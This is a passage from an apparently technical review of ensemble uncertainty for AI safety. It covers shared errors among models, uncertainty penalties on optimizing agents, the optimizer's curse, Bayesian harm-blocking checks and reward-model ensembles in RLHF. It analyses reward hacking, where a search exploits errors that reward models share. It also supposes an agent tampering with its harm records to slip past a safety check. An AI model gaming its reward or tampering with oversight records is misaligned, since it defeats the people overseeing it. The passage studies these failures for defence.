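The score for clothing fell by half, yet the ranking improved slightly because the score for digits fell even faster. On this task, the collapse does little harm to a user who sets a new threshold for each network. But a user who kept a threshold of 0.15 from the smallest network would refuse the average clothing image on that network and accept it at width 32. An uncertainty penalty has the same weakness, since a coefficient that suits a small model subtracts too little from a large one.

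The proposed fix is to split the wide network into the smaller networks hidden inside it. Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from one wide MNIST network by learning which rows and columns of the weights each should keep, with a training objective that rewarded low error and different selections. Their mutual information nearly matched that of ten separately trained wide networks. For large image classifiers, he used a simpler method. These networks average over a grid of image positions before the final decision, so he removed the averaging and treated the prediction at each position as a member. With the full grid of 49 positions, disagreement tracked accuracy better than the original network's entropy did for two of three convolutional networks and slightly worse for the third. Calibration was worse for all three. Kirsch presents this as consistent with hidden ensembling, not as proof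 of it. The extracted members also all come from one trained network, so they are unlikely to expose a mistake that training built into the whole network.

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles* gives partial support. In it, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved that an infinite ensemble of models with fixed random features and more parameters than data points makes the same predictions as a single infinitely wide model. Kirsch also cites a theory in which infinitely wide networks reach the same function from any random start. Young found a different result in linear models. Gradient descent changes the weights only in directions that the training inputs span, so each member keeps its random starting weights in every other direction. If the starting weights have standard deviation $\alpha$, the ensemble's variance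 at an input $x$ is

$$\alpha^2 \,\|x_\perp\|^2$$

where $x_\perp$ is the part of $x$ outside that span. Ensembles of 256 models with 60 weights and 20 training points matched this formula with a median error of 1.9 percent. The disagreement on unfamiliar inputs is therefore whatever the choice of $\alpha$ makes it, and it equals the true epistemic variance only if $\alpha$ happens to match the scale of the prior.

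Small ensembles shrink the measured disagreement further. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) derives which combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a finite number of members can produce. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and the members' average probability for B is 5 percent. Two members disagree most if one gives B no probability and the other gives it 10 percent, which yields a mutual information of 0.05 bits. Ten members can reach 0.19 bits if one gives each class 50 percent and the other nine are certain of A. Large networks are usually confident, so their predictions fall more often in the range where this limit applies. In image classifiers with 4 to 41 million parameters, the paper found that the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20 percent for the largest networks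 and rose again with more members. Larger networks were still better at detecting unfamiliar classes.

Disagreement can also collapse for reasons other than model size. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found the collapse at ordinary sizes in graph networks, which work on data such as road or social networks. The ensemble members agreed even on shifted data where errors grew. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes the collapse to poor approximation of the posterior, not to mutual information itself. It adds a term to ensemble training meant to make uncertainty respond properly to the amount of data. It reports that this restored the expected trends with both data and model size without reducing accuracy.

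### Splitting the error into shared and individual parts

A repaired score would still measure disagreement, so it matters how much of the error disagreement can reflect. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked this out for models that give each answer a numerical score, such as reward models. Let $q$ be the true quality of an answer, and let member $j$ of $J$ give it the score

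$$r_j = q + c + u_j$$

The shared error $c$ is the same for every member, and the individual errors $u_j$ are independent of $c$ and of each other. All errors average to zero over the possible answers. The ensemble's score is the mean, $\bar r = q + c + \bar u$, so its error is $c + \bar u$. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

Averaging divides the individual part by $J$ and leaves the shared part alone. The disagreement uses each member's distance from the mean, $r_j - \bar r = u_j - \bar u$, from which $q$ and $c$ have both cancelled. The expected disagreement is

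$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}(r_j - \bar r)^2\Big] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

If each member's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two members' errors have correlation $\rho$, then $\mathrm{Var}(c) = \rho\sigma^2$ and $\mathrm{Var}(u) = (1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Take five members with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.8$. The shared variance is 0.8 and the individual variance 0.2, so the variance of the mean error is $0.8 + 0.2/5 = 0.84$, and the expected disagreement is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. Five fully independent members would have cut the variance of the mean error to 0.2. The number of independent members that would give the same 0.84 is

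$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho} = \frac{5}{4.2} \approx 1.2$$

| Members | Correlation | Variance of the mean error | Expected disagreement | Effective members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.25 |

Adding 95 members hardly changes the result, because the effective number of members cannot exceed $1/\rho$. The two middle columns add up to 1 in every row, so at a fixed error per member, an ensemble whose members disagree more is more accurate. A user who took the disagreement in the second row as an estimate of the ensemble's error would expect a typical error of 0.4, the square root of 0.16, but the actual typical error is 0.92.

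If the errors are also Gaussian, the disagreement on a given answer is statistically independent of the ensemble's error on it. Discarding the answers with the most disagreement would then do no better than discarding answers at random. Disagreement does better than random in ordinary tests because the typical size of real errors varies between inputs. The shared and individual parts are often both large on a hard input, so high disagreement, which reflects only the individual parts, often accompanies a large shared part. A search that increases $c$ while keeping the $u_j$ small removes this relationship.

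Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured a similar split in real models. Some of a language model's loss in predicting the next word is unavoidable, because text is not fully predictable. The avoidable part of an average ensemble member's loss divides exactly into the amount that combining the members removes, which they call visible, and the amount that remains, which they call invisible. Both shrink as models grow. In one family of models, a tenfold increase in parameters cut the visible part by about 31 percent and the invisible part by about 42 percent. Disagreement therefore fell as the models grew, but it accounted for a larger share of the avoidable loss, because the visible part grew by about a fifth relative to the invisible part.

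The size of this trend depends on an estimate of the unavoidable loss, which nobody knows exactly. The trend also describes the average split over ordinary, recent web text, so it is weak evidence about the exceptions that a search for bad inputs targets.

### Why the members' scores cannot reveal the shared part

A better formula than the variance might seem able to detect shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove that none can, with an argument of a few lines. Take any function $h$ of the answer that averages to zero, and imagine a second world in which the true quality is $q' = q + h$ and the shared error is $c' = c - h$. Every member's score is then

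$$r_j' = (q + h) + (c - h) + u_j = r_j$$

The scores for every answer are identical in both worlds, so any quantity computed from them is identical too, whether it is a variance, an entropy, the lowest score, or the output of another network trained on them. But the ensemble's error differs by $h$. For example, if five reward models all rate an answer two points above average, the answer may be excellent, or it may be average and all five models overrate it by two points.

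The proof assumes nothing about the true quality, so information from outside the scores can distinguish between true qualities that fit the same scores. For example, a held-out set of answers with known quality reveals the models' shared error on similar answers. That measurement must also hold for answers that a search chose because they differ from the held-out ones. The same limit applies to classifiers, since the sampled probabilities for an image do not change with its true label.

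The outside check also has to be accurate. Researchers often use one stronger model as a stand-in for true quality. Afrin and Shihab show that if this model makes random errors with variance $\tau^2$, those errors add exactly $\tau^2$ to the apparent shared variance and leave the disagreement unchanged. Two stand-ins with independent errors would solve the problem, because the covariance between the two sets of measured errors contains only the real shared variance. But independent stand-ins are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two strong judges from different model families and found a rank correlation between them of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions.

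### What makes errors shared

The clearest source of errors that models share is their training data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) separates errors caused by the randomness of training from errors caused by the particular dataset. Separate training runs may settle on different answers where the data leave the answer open, and their disagreement reveals this, but when the data lack something, every run fails together. Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to a group that a lender's model should approve, and only examples of the group would reveal this. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37 percent chance of containing nobody from the group, and any number of models trained on that sample may then reject the same people. With 5,000 people the chance falls to 0.7 percent. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every training method needs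 a dataset larger by a factor proportional to $\log(1/\gamma)$ to bring the chance of joint failure down to $\gamma$.

Architecture appears to affect which errors networks share less than training data does, at least for images. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) measured how often pairs of networks make errors on the same images, beyond what their accuracy implies. Changing the training set from ordinary ImageNet photographs to versions with altered textures reduced this overlap more than changing the architecture did. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) found that changing the architecture altered the overlap about as little as random variation in the graphics hardware did. It attributes this to the images, most of which are either classified correctly by nearly all networks or misclassified by nearly all. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and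 Features* (2023) found that networks that rely on more of the same features share more errors, even across architectures, but that having few features in common did not guarantee different errors.

Language models from different companies also share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Pairs from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after accounting for company and architecture, so an ensemble of the best available models may share many errors.

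Other tests show how shared errors reduce the benefit of using several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges by the formula above. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, or 5.1 percent, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In Afrin and Shihab's own tests, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

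Researchers disagree on whether avoiding models from the same family helps. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated quantities to the nearest order of magnitude. The correlation between two models' errors was about 0.65 on robust measures, and models of the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. Kim and colleagues found a family effect, but they studied hundreds of models, which made an effect easier to detect. Hard questions and wrong answer keys would also produce shared errors, and no choice of models would remove those.

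### Making the members differ

Training each member from scratch gives more disagreement than any shortcut that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried. Since this multiplies the cost, engineers often train one model part of the way and then continue it several times with the data in different orders. The loss of disagreement follows a simple law in their experiments. If the members share a fraction $s$ of their training, the share of disagreement lost, compared with fully separate runs, is about

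$$0.857\, s^{0.445}$$

Members that separate halfway through training lose about 63 percent, and members that separate for the last tenth lose about 82 percent. Ensembles that share a trained model and differ only in small added sets of weights, known as LoRA adapters, disagreed only a quarter to half as much as full models branching from the same point. Many ensembles of language models share their early training in one of these ways to save money, which partly explains their low disagreement.

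Rewarding disagreement directly helped little. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues penalized similarity between ensemble members during training. The members disagreed more at every model size but predicted worse individually, which cancelled most of the gain. The extra disagreement came mainly from new individual errors, not from exposing shared ones.

Training ensemble members on different data addresses a more direct cause of their shared errors. If each member trains on its own independent sample and gets a given input wrong with probability $q$, then $k$ members all get it wrong with probability $q^k$. For $q = 0.1$ and five members, that is one in 100,000. Five members need five times as much data, though, and the samples must be independent. Subsets of one collection work less well because they all lack whatever the collectors left out. When Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on different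 subsets of MNIST, most adversarial images made for one also fooled the other.

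## Agents that maximise a learned concept under an uncertainty penalty

One remedy for errors caused by gaps in the training set is to give each model its own data. Another is to have the system detect a gap and ask a person about it. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues call this problem inductive ambiguity identification in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016). The system should detect when its training data fit more than one concept and ask which one its users meant.

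### Noticing that the data fit several concepts

Their main example is an old parable in which the US army trains a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does suspiciously well, and researchers find that every photograph of a Soviet tank was taken on a sunny day and every photograph of an American tank on a cloudy one, so the network has learned to measure brightness. The story may never have happened, and *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page about AI alignment on the website Arbital, calls it a fable. But the computer scientist Tom Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues of a similar case in his own laboratory. A classifier identified types of bugs on microscope slides by the size of the bubbles, which differed between types because the lab had prepared them on different days.

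A person looking at the tank photographs could see that the labels might refer to tanks, weather or brightness, and would ask which was meant. Arbital distinguishes this from asking about borderline cases. A system that has already settled on brightness might show its user random pixels at intermediate light levels. The user would answer "not a tank" every time, and the system would conclude that only very bright pictures count. A useful question is about a picture whose label depends on which concept is meant, such as an American tank in sunshine.

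A Bayesian uncertainty score can find such pictures only if the competing hypotheses are in the posterior and among the sampled models. Suppose the posterior gives equal weight to two hypotheses, that the label depends on tank type and that it depends on brightness. For an American tank under clouds, both predict "American", so the mutual information is zero. For an American tank in sunshine, they predict opposite labels, so the mutual information is one bit and the system asks for the label. Taylor and colleagues say the hard part is having the right variables, here one that tracks how much the light matters. If every network in an ensemble learns brightness, the simpler pattern, they all label the sunny American tank Soviet and the system doesn't ask.

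KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, a framework from 2008, shows what a full solution would look like. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far and answers only when they all agree. Otherwise it asks for the label, which rules out at least one hypothesis. With $N$ hypotheses that each give definite answers, it asks at most $N-1$ times. Its answers are always correct because the true hypothesis is never ruled out and must agree with each one. This holds for any input, including one an adversary picked.

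The guarantee requires the true hypothesis to be on the list from the start. Taylor and colleagues say that efficient KWIK methods exist only for simple families, such as small finite sets and linear functions of a few variables. A version that relaxes the requirement can need a number of labels exponential in the number of dimensions, even when the hypotheses are linear.

### When the system chooses its own inputs

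A tank classifier labels the photographs it is given, while an agent can use a learned concept as a goal and search for things that fit it. Taylor and colleagues imagine training a system on 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then asking it to make a screwdriver. If it builds the object that its classifier rates highest, or the cheapest one that passes, it may make an extremely small one. The training set probably had no tiny objects as negative examples, since nobody had a reason to collect them. A system that accepted only exact matches to its training examples would make the opposite error and could never make anything.

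They suggest something in between, a conservative concept that contains only the objects the system considers unambiguously positive. An uncertainty penalty is the numerical version of this idea. Let $\hat v(x)$ be the predicted value of an option $x$, $U(x)$ its uncertainty score, and $X$ the set of options that the search can reach. The agent chooses

$$x^\star = \arg\max_{x \in X}\; \big[\hat v(x) - \lambda\, U(x)\big]$$

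where the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much predicted value the agent gives up to avoid a unit of uncertainty.

The penalty has to be explicit, because an agent that maximises expected value may ignore uncertainty. *All I know is Goodhart* describes an agent that knows its objective is only a proxy and has a symmetric distribution over the error. Overestimates and underestimates of the same size are equally likely, so they cancel in the expectation, and the agent maximises the proxy exactly as it would if it were certain the proxy was correct.

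### What the penalty guarantees

Let $v(x)$ be the true value, and suppose the prediction is never off by more than the penalty:

$$|v(x) - \hat v(x)| \le \lambda\, U(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

Then for any alternative $x$,

$$v(x^\star) \;\ge\; \hat v(x^\star) - \lambda U(x^\star) \;\ge\; \hat v(x) - \lambda U(x) \;\ge\; v(x) - 2\lambda U(x)$$

The first step applies the premise to the chosen option, the second holds because the agent chose the highest penalised score, and the third applies the premise to the alternative. The chosen option is therefore worse than any alternative by at most twice that alternative's penalty. If some good option is also well understood, and so has a small penalty, the agent will do nearly as well as that option.

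If $\lambda = 1$, and option A has a predicted value of 10 with uncertainty 1 while option B has 14 with uncertainty 6, the penalised scores are 9 and 8, so the agent takes A. B might really be worth 20 and A only 9, a loss of 11, which is within the guaranteed maximum of 12. If there is also an option C with a predicted value of 12, uncertainty 0.5 and a true value of 2, its penalised score is 11.5, so the agent takes C and gets 2. The premise still holds for A and B, but the guarantee fails because C's true value is far outside its uncertainty.

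The premise has two parts. First, the prediction must not underrate the alternative by more than the penalty. A designer who only wants to match one known good option can check this for that option alone. Second, the prediction must not overrate the chosen option by more than the penalty. Nobody knows in advance which option the search will choose, so this must hold for every option the search can reach.

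Testing typical inputs is therefore weak evidence that the penalty works, as it was for selective prediction. Even an unguided search can find errors that a small test misses. If the prediction badly overrates one option in 10,000, a search over 10,000 random options has a 63 percent chance of including at least one, and the agent will choose it if it scores higher than the rest. A larger $\lambda$ makes the penalty cover the overestimate for more options, but it doesn't help where $U$ is zero. A very large $\lambda$ also makes the agent choose the option with the least uncertainty, almost regardless of its value.

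### How the error grows with the search

When the premise fails, the size of the error depends on how hard the agent searches. Afrin and Shihab bound it for the simplest search, which draws $K$ candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest average score from an ensemble. Let $z_k$ be the ensemble's error on candidate $k$. Assume that the errors average to zero and that their tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance $V$. Then for any positive number $s$,

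$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k z_k\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{s}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{s \max_k z_k}\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{s}\ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{s z_k}\big] \;\le\; \frac{\ln K}{s} + \frac{sV}{2}$$

The first step uses the convexity of the exponential. The second replaces the largest of $K$ positive terms with their sum, and the third uses the assumption about the tails. The right-hand side is smallest at $s = \sqrt{2\ln K / V}$, which gives

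$$\text{expected overstatement} \;\le\; \sqrt{2V \ln K}$$

The expected loss in true quality, compared with the best candidate in the batch, is at most twice this. The factor of two arises, as in the penalty guarantee, because the agent may overrate its choice and also underrate the best candidate.

In an ensemble of ten members whose shared and individual errors each have variance 1, the error of the average prediction has variance $1 + 1/10 = 1.1$. If all 10,000 candidates are equally good, any increase in score from the search is error. The bound is $\sqrt{2 \times 1.1 \times 9.21} \approx 4.5$, and the expected overstatement is about 4.0 if the errors are Gaussian and independent across candidates. The table gives the same calculation for other searches and ensembles.

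| Candidates | Bound, ten members | Expected, ten members | Expected, one member | Expected, unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 4.9 |

The error grows slowly with the number of candidates, and the first ten ensemble members remove most of the error that an ensemble can remove. At 10,000 candidates the overstatement is 4.0, of which about 3.7 is error the members share and 0.4 is individual error that remains after averaging.

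A penalty on disagreement barely reduces the 3.7, because the shared error cancels out of the members' disagreement. Suppose the agent subtracts the standard deviation of the ten scores ($\lambda = 1$). This is about 0.9 for a typical candidate and varies little, so subtracting it hardly changes the candidates' order. The expected overstatement falls only to about 3.95. The penalty on the chosen candidate is about 0.75, so its penalised score is still about 3.2 too high. Covering the error on that candidate would require $\lambda$ above 5, but with a larger $\lambda$ the search picks a different candidate, on which the members happen to agree even more closely. In Afrin and Shihab's test with five real judges, an uncertainty penalty did no measurably better than the plain average.

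The example is harsher than most real searches, because real candidates differ in quality. If true quality also has variance 1, the best of 10,000 candidates lies on average about 3.9 above the mean, and the one the ensemble picks lies about 2.7 above it. The agent overestimates its choice but still chooses well. In this Gaussian setting, more search always improves the expected result. It could make the result worse if, for example, the errors had heavier tails than the quality, or the highest scores lay in a region where the score no longer tracked quality.

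A search that learns from its own scores can easily reach such a region. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to these searches, but only if the errors on the next candidate still average to zero and keep the same tails given all earlier results. Following the gradient of the score breaks this condition because it leads towards overrated inputs. For the linear score over 10,000 pixels described earlier, the best of 10,000 random patterns of changes shifts the score about four times as far as a typical pattern, while a single gradient step shifts it a hundred times as far as a typical pattern.

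### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies overstatement by selection in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen project's estimate is too high on average, because an upward error makes a project more likely to be chosen. With three projects of equal true value and a standard error of 1, the chosen project's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.85 on average.

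The effect shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. They published a correction in 2007 after a consultant found an error in their simulation. When the true values are one standard error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 rather than 0.22. When they are two standard errors apart, it is 0.21 rather than 0.05, even though the analyst then picks the best option 92 percent of the time.

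Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* illustrates the curse with ten options. Five are each worth \$10, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard error of \$2. The other five are each worth −\$20, with a standard error of \$100. The highest estimate among the second five averages about \$96, so the agent picks one of these bad options roughly nine times in ten.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. Treat the true values as draws from a prior with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. If an estimate $\hat v$ has error variance $\sigma^2$, and both distributions are Gaussian, the best guess at the true value is

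$$m + \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma^2}\,(\hat v - m)$$

The ten options have a mean of −\$5 and a standard deviation of \$15. With this prior, the formula shrinks the \$96 estimate to about −\$3 and leaves a \$12 estimate from the first group nearly unchanged. Subtracting one standard error also works here, since it lowers the \$96 estimate to −\$4 and the \$12 estimate only to \$10.

Both corrections rely on knowing the standard errors. If the agent mistakenly believes that one of the bad options has a standard error of \$2, neither correction reduces that option's estimate by much, and the agent picks it more than a third of the time. Arbital argues that a search over a very wide space will select for such mistakes in the prior or the error estimates. An uncertainty score supplies the standard errors for a learned concept, so an uncertainty hole is a mistake of this kind.

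### An attacker and an agent compared

An agent that maximises a penalised score is in effect running an adaptive attack, but its circumstances differ from an attacker's, mostly in ways that make its search easier.

| | Attacker on a classifier | Agent maximising a learned concept |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A wrong answer that passes the threshold | A high predicted value with a low penalty |
| Gradients | Needs the weights, or a good substitute model | Often has them, because the model is part of the agent |
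| Size of the change | Limited to a small budget around a given input | No limit unless the designer sets one |
| Search space | Small changes to one image or record | Any plan, design or text that the agent can produce |

The agent is probably less efficient at fooling the model than a deliberate attacker. An attacker looks for errors and usually knows the right answer, while the agent only comes across errors that raise its score. The agent also maximises a weighted sum of value and certainty, a form of objective that Feng and colleagues found weaker than pursuing the two goals in turn.

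An attacker keeps the change to an input small so that a person would still give it its original label, which also keeps the search close to real data. The agent has no such limit on the size of the change, so it can move to regions that look nothing like the training set, where some inputs get wrongly low uncertainty estimates. In practice, it is limited to options it can bring about.

The penalty itself might be expected to act as a boundary, but whether it does depends on its form. Consider an ensemble of linear models and an agent that moves a distance $t$ in some direction. If the average prediction rises by $a$ per unit of distance and the standard deviation of the members' predictions by $b$, the penalised score changes by

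$$t\,(a - \lambda b)$$

Suppose that after the agent moves a distance $t$ in some direction, the ensemble's mean score is $ta$, with $a$ positive, and its standard deviation is $tb$. Penalising the standard deviation with weight $\lambda$ gives $t(a - \lambda b)$, which keeps rising with distance if $a$ is larger than $\lambda b$. Penalising the variance instead gives $ta - \lambda t^2 b^2$, which eventually falls if $b$ is not zero. If all the members agree along that direction, $b$ is zero and neither penalty stops the agent.

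An uncertainty penalty on a learned value may work better than an uncertainty threshold on a classifier. Class probabilities cannot exceed 1, so pushing an input hard enough toward one class makes every sampled classifier output nearly the same probability. Predicted values have no such limit, so models that rely on different features tend to give increasingly different predictions far from the data.

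### Caution with an exact posterior

Sampled networks give no reason to think that the penalty's premise holds everywhere, but an exact posterior can. Suppose that one hypothesis is true and that it has posterior weight $p$. For any option, let $d$ be the distance between the true hypothesis's prediction and the posterior average. The remaining hypotheses, with total weight $1-p$, must then lie on average $dp/(1-p)$ on the other side of the average. Adding the two contributions gives a variance $\sigma^2$ of at least $d^2 p/(1-p)$, so

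$$d \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}\;\sigma$$

With $\lambda$ equal to that square root and the posterior standard deviation as the uncertainty score, the premise holds for every option, however the agent found it. The required $\lambda$ is 1 for $p = 0.5$ and 100 for $p = 0.0001$.

Sampling loses this protection. If the true hypothesis has a weight of 1 percent, ten samples from an exact posterior have only about a 10 percent chance of including it. When they miss it, they may all agree on an overestimate.

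Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, avoid this by using the worst case instead of the spread. Their idealised agent has a prior over a countable set of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the full history. At each step the agent ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps just enough of the top ones to cover a fixed share $\beta$ of the total, such as 95 percent. It then follows the policy whose worst expected reward among those models is highest. It lets a mentor choose the action instead if doing so might do much better, or if every policy has a worst case of zero.

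Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the chance of asking the mentor falls to zero. The agent can do better than the mentor. If the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time.

Their safety theorem says that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, whatever the event is. The designers don't have to describe it. For any such event $E$, the set of world-models includes a twin of the true one, identical until $E$ happens and with zero reward for ever afterwards. While $E$ has never happened, the data cannot distinguish the twin from the truth, so the ratio $c_E$ of their weights stays fixed. The truth's own posterior weight rarely falls far below its prior weight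 $w$, because the expected value of its inverse does not grow over time. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the twin therefore stays among the kept models, and any plan that causes $E$ has a worst case of zero. The agent avoids it or asks the mentor. The probability that this protection lasts for the agent's whole lifetime is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w}$$

If $w = 0.01$ and $c_E = 0.1$, a 99 percent guarantee needs $\beta = 0.99999$. Letting the mentor choose every action for a period can raise the starting weight of the truth and relax this requirement. The theorem applies to good and bad novelty alike, so the agent would not be the first to do something useful either. Cohen and Hutter say the method is tractable only when the set of models is very simple.

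*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to a separate check that blocks an agent's actions. If one of the candidate theories is correct, the highest estimate of harm among them is at least as high as the correct one, even if most of the theories underestimate it. The check keeps a theory only if it has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all more likely theories. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the highest estimate of harm among the kept theories is never below the true one. This holds at all times and for every action under consideration, including actions that a search picked.

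They tested the check on a small game. On each of 25 turns, the agent takes one of ten actions, whose average rewards depend on a hidden string of ten bits. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the game "explodes" and ends, so high reward conflicts with safety. There are only 1,024 possible strings, so the agent can compute the posterior exactly. With $\alpha$ near 0, the check rejected almost every action, and the agent earned little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the check did about as well as averaging the harm estimates over the posterior. The true string had a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives no guarantee once $\alpha$ is above about 0.001. Even when the check limits the risk of each action, the risk adds up over many actions. Twenty-five actions with a 10 percent chance of harm each give a 93 percent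 chance of harm overall.

Bengio and colleagues also consider two theories that make the same predictions as long as harm is recorded correctly. In one, the harm variable means that harm has occurred, and in the other it means that someone has recorded harm. With a small enough $\alpha$, both are kept, so if tampering with the records is harmful under the first theory, the check can block the initial attempt to tamper. This is inductive ambiguity again, and an exact posterior handles it by keeping both readings. Once tampering succeeds, the evidence starts to favour the wrong theory.

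All of these results assume that the true hypothesis is in the set and keeps enough weight. If it is missing and the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses that best match the data's distribution, and these may be badly wrong about the rare options that a search finds. Arbital gives an extreme example, in which designers define human values by some property of human brains. At first the agent knows little about brains, so it is cautious and treats human objections as evidence. Later it scans a brain, resolves its uncertainty, and concludes that the definition favours giving people heroin. Shouts of "stop" no longer change its estimate, because it was only ever uncertain about what the definition implied, not about whether the definition was right.

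A practical version would also have to estimate the posterior with a neural network. Bengio and colleagues list the resulting errors as an open problem, and ask how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the choice of priors for such Bayesian systems as an open problem. It also notes that nobody knows how to check efficiently whether GFlowNets, the networks Bengio's programme proposes for sampling hypotheses, have learned the right distribution.

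## Experiments with reward-model ensembles and learned simulators

The guarantees for cautious agents assume a posterior that contains the true hypothesis, and nobody can compute one for a large network. Engineers instead penalise disagreement among a few trained networks, and only experiments can show how well this works. Most of the experiments concern reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models to follow instructions. People compare pairs of answers to a prompt, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and engineers then optimise the language model to score highly on the reward model.

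### A large model in place of human judges

Measuring overoptimization requires knowing the true quality of many thousands of answers, and paying people to rate them is expensive. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton instead used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labeled pairs of answers, and they trained much smaller reward models, called proxies, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. Overoptimization has begun when the gold score is falling while the proxy score is still rising.

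The optimisation takes one of two forms. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged, draws n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning, usually with the PPO algorithm, changes the model's weights in many small steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers measure the amount of optimisation in both methods by the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. For best-of-n this is about $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or only 8.4 for 12,500 samples. Reinforcement learning goes much further, so engineers usually add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model drifts from its starting point. This penalty restrains all drift, including drift towards answers that the reward model rates correctly.

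The test bed's weakness is that it treats the gold model's scores as correct even when they are wrong. If both the gold model and the proxies overrate long answers, the language model can learn to write needlessly long answers and the gold score will rise.

### Three ways to combine the members

Suppose that $k$ reward models give an answer the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$, with average $\bar R$. The experiments mostly use one of three rules:

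$$\text{mean: } \bar R \qquad \text{worst case: } \min_i R_i \qquad \text{variance penalty: } \bar R - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i}(R_i - \bar R)^2$$

Some studies subtract the standard deviation instead of the variance. The table applies the rules to three invented answers, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Answer | Scores from five members | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
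| B | 5, 5, 5, 1, −1 | 3 | −1 | −0.2 |
| C | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The mean ranks B above A because B's three high scores outweigh its two low ones, while the other two rules rank A above B. All three rules rank C highest, even if its true quality is zero and every ensemble member overestimates it.

Members' scores are also hard to compare, because a reward model learns only from the difference between its scores for two answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all its scores for that prompt leaves its training loss unchanged. If one member's constant is very low, that member always has the lowest score, so the others have no effect on the worst-case rule. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fixed this by adding a small training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

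The three rules look like separate inventions, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them all from one formula. Treat the members' scores as a probability distribution $p$. An imaginary adversary may replace $p$ with any distribution $Q$ but pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence between them. The score that survives the adversary is

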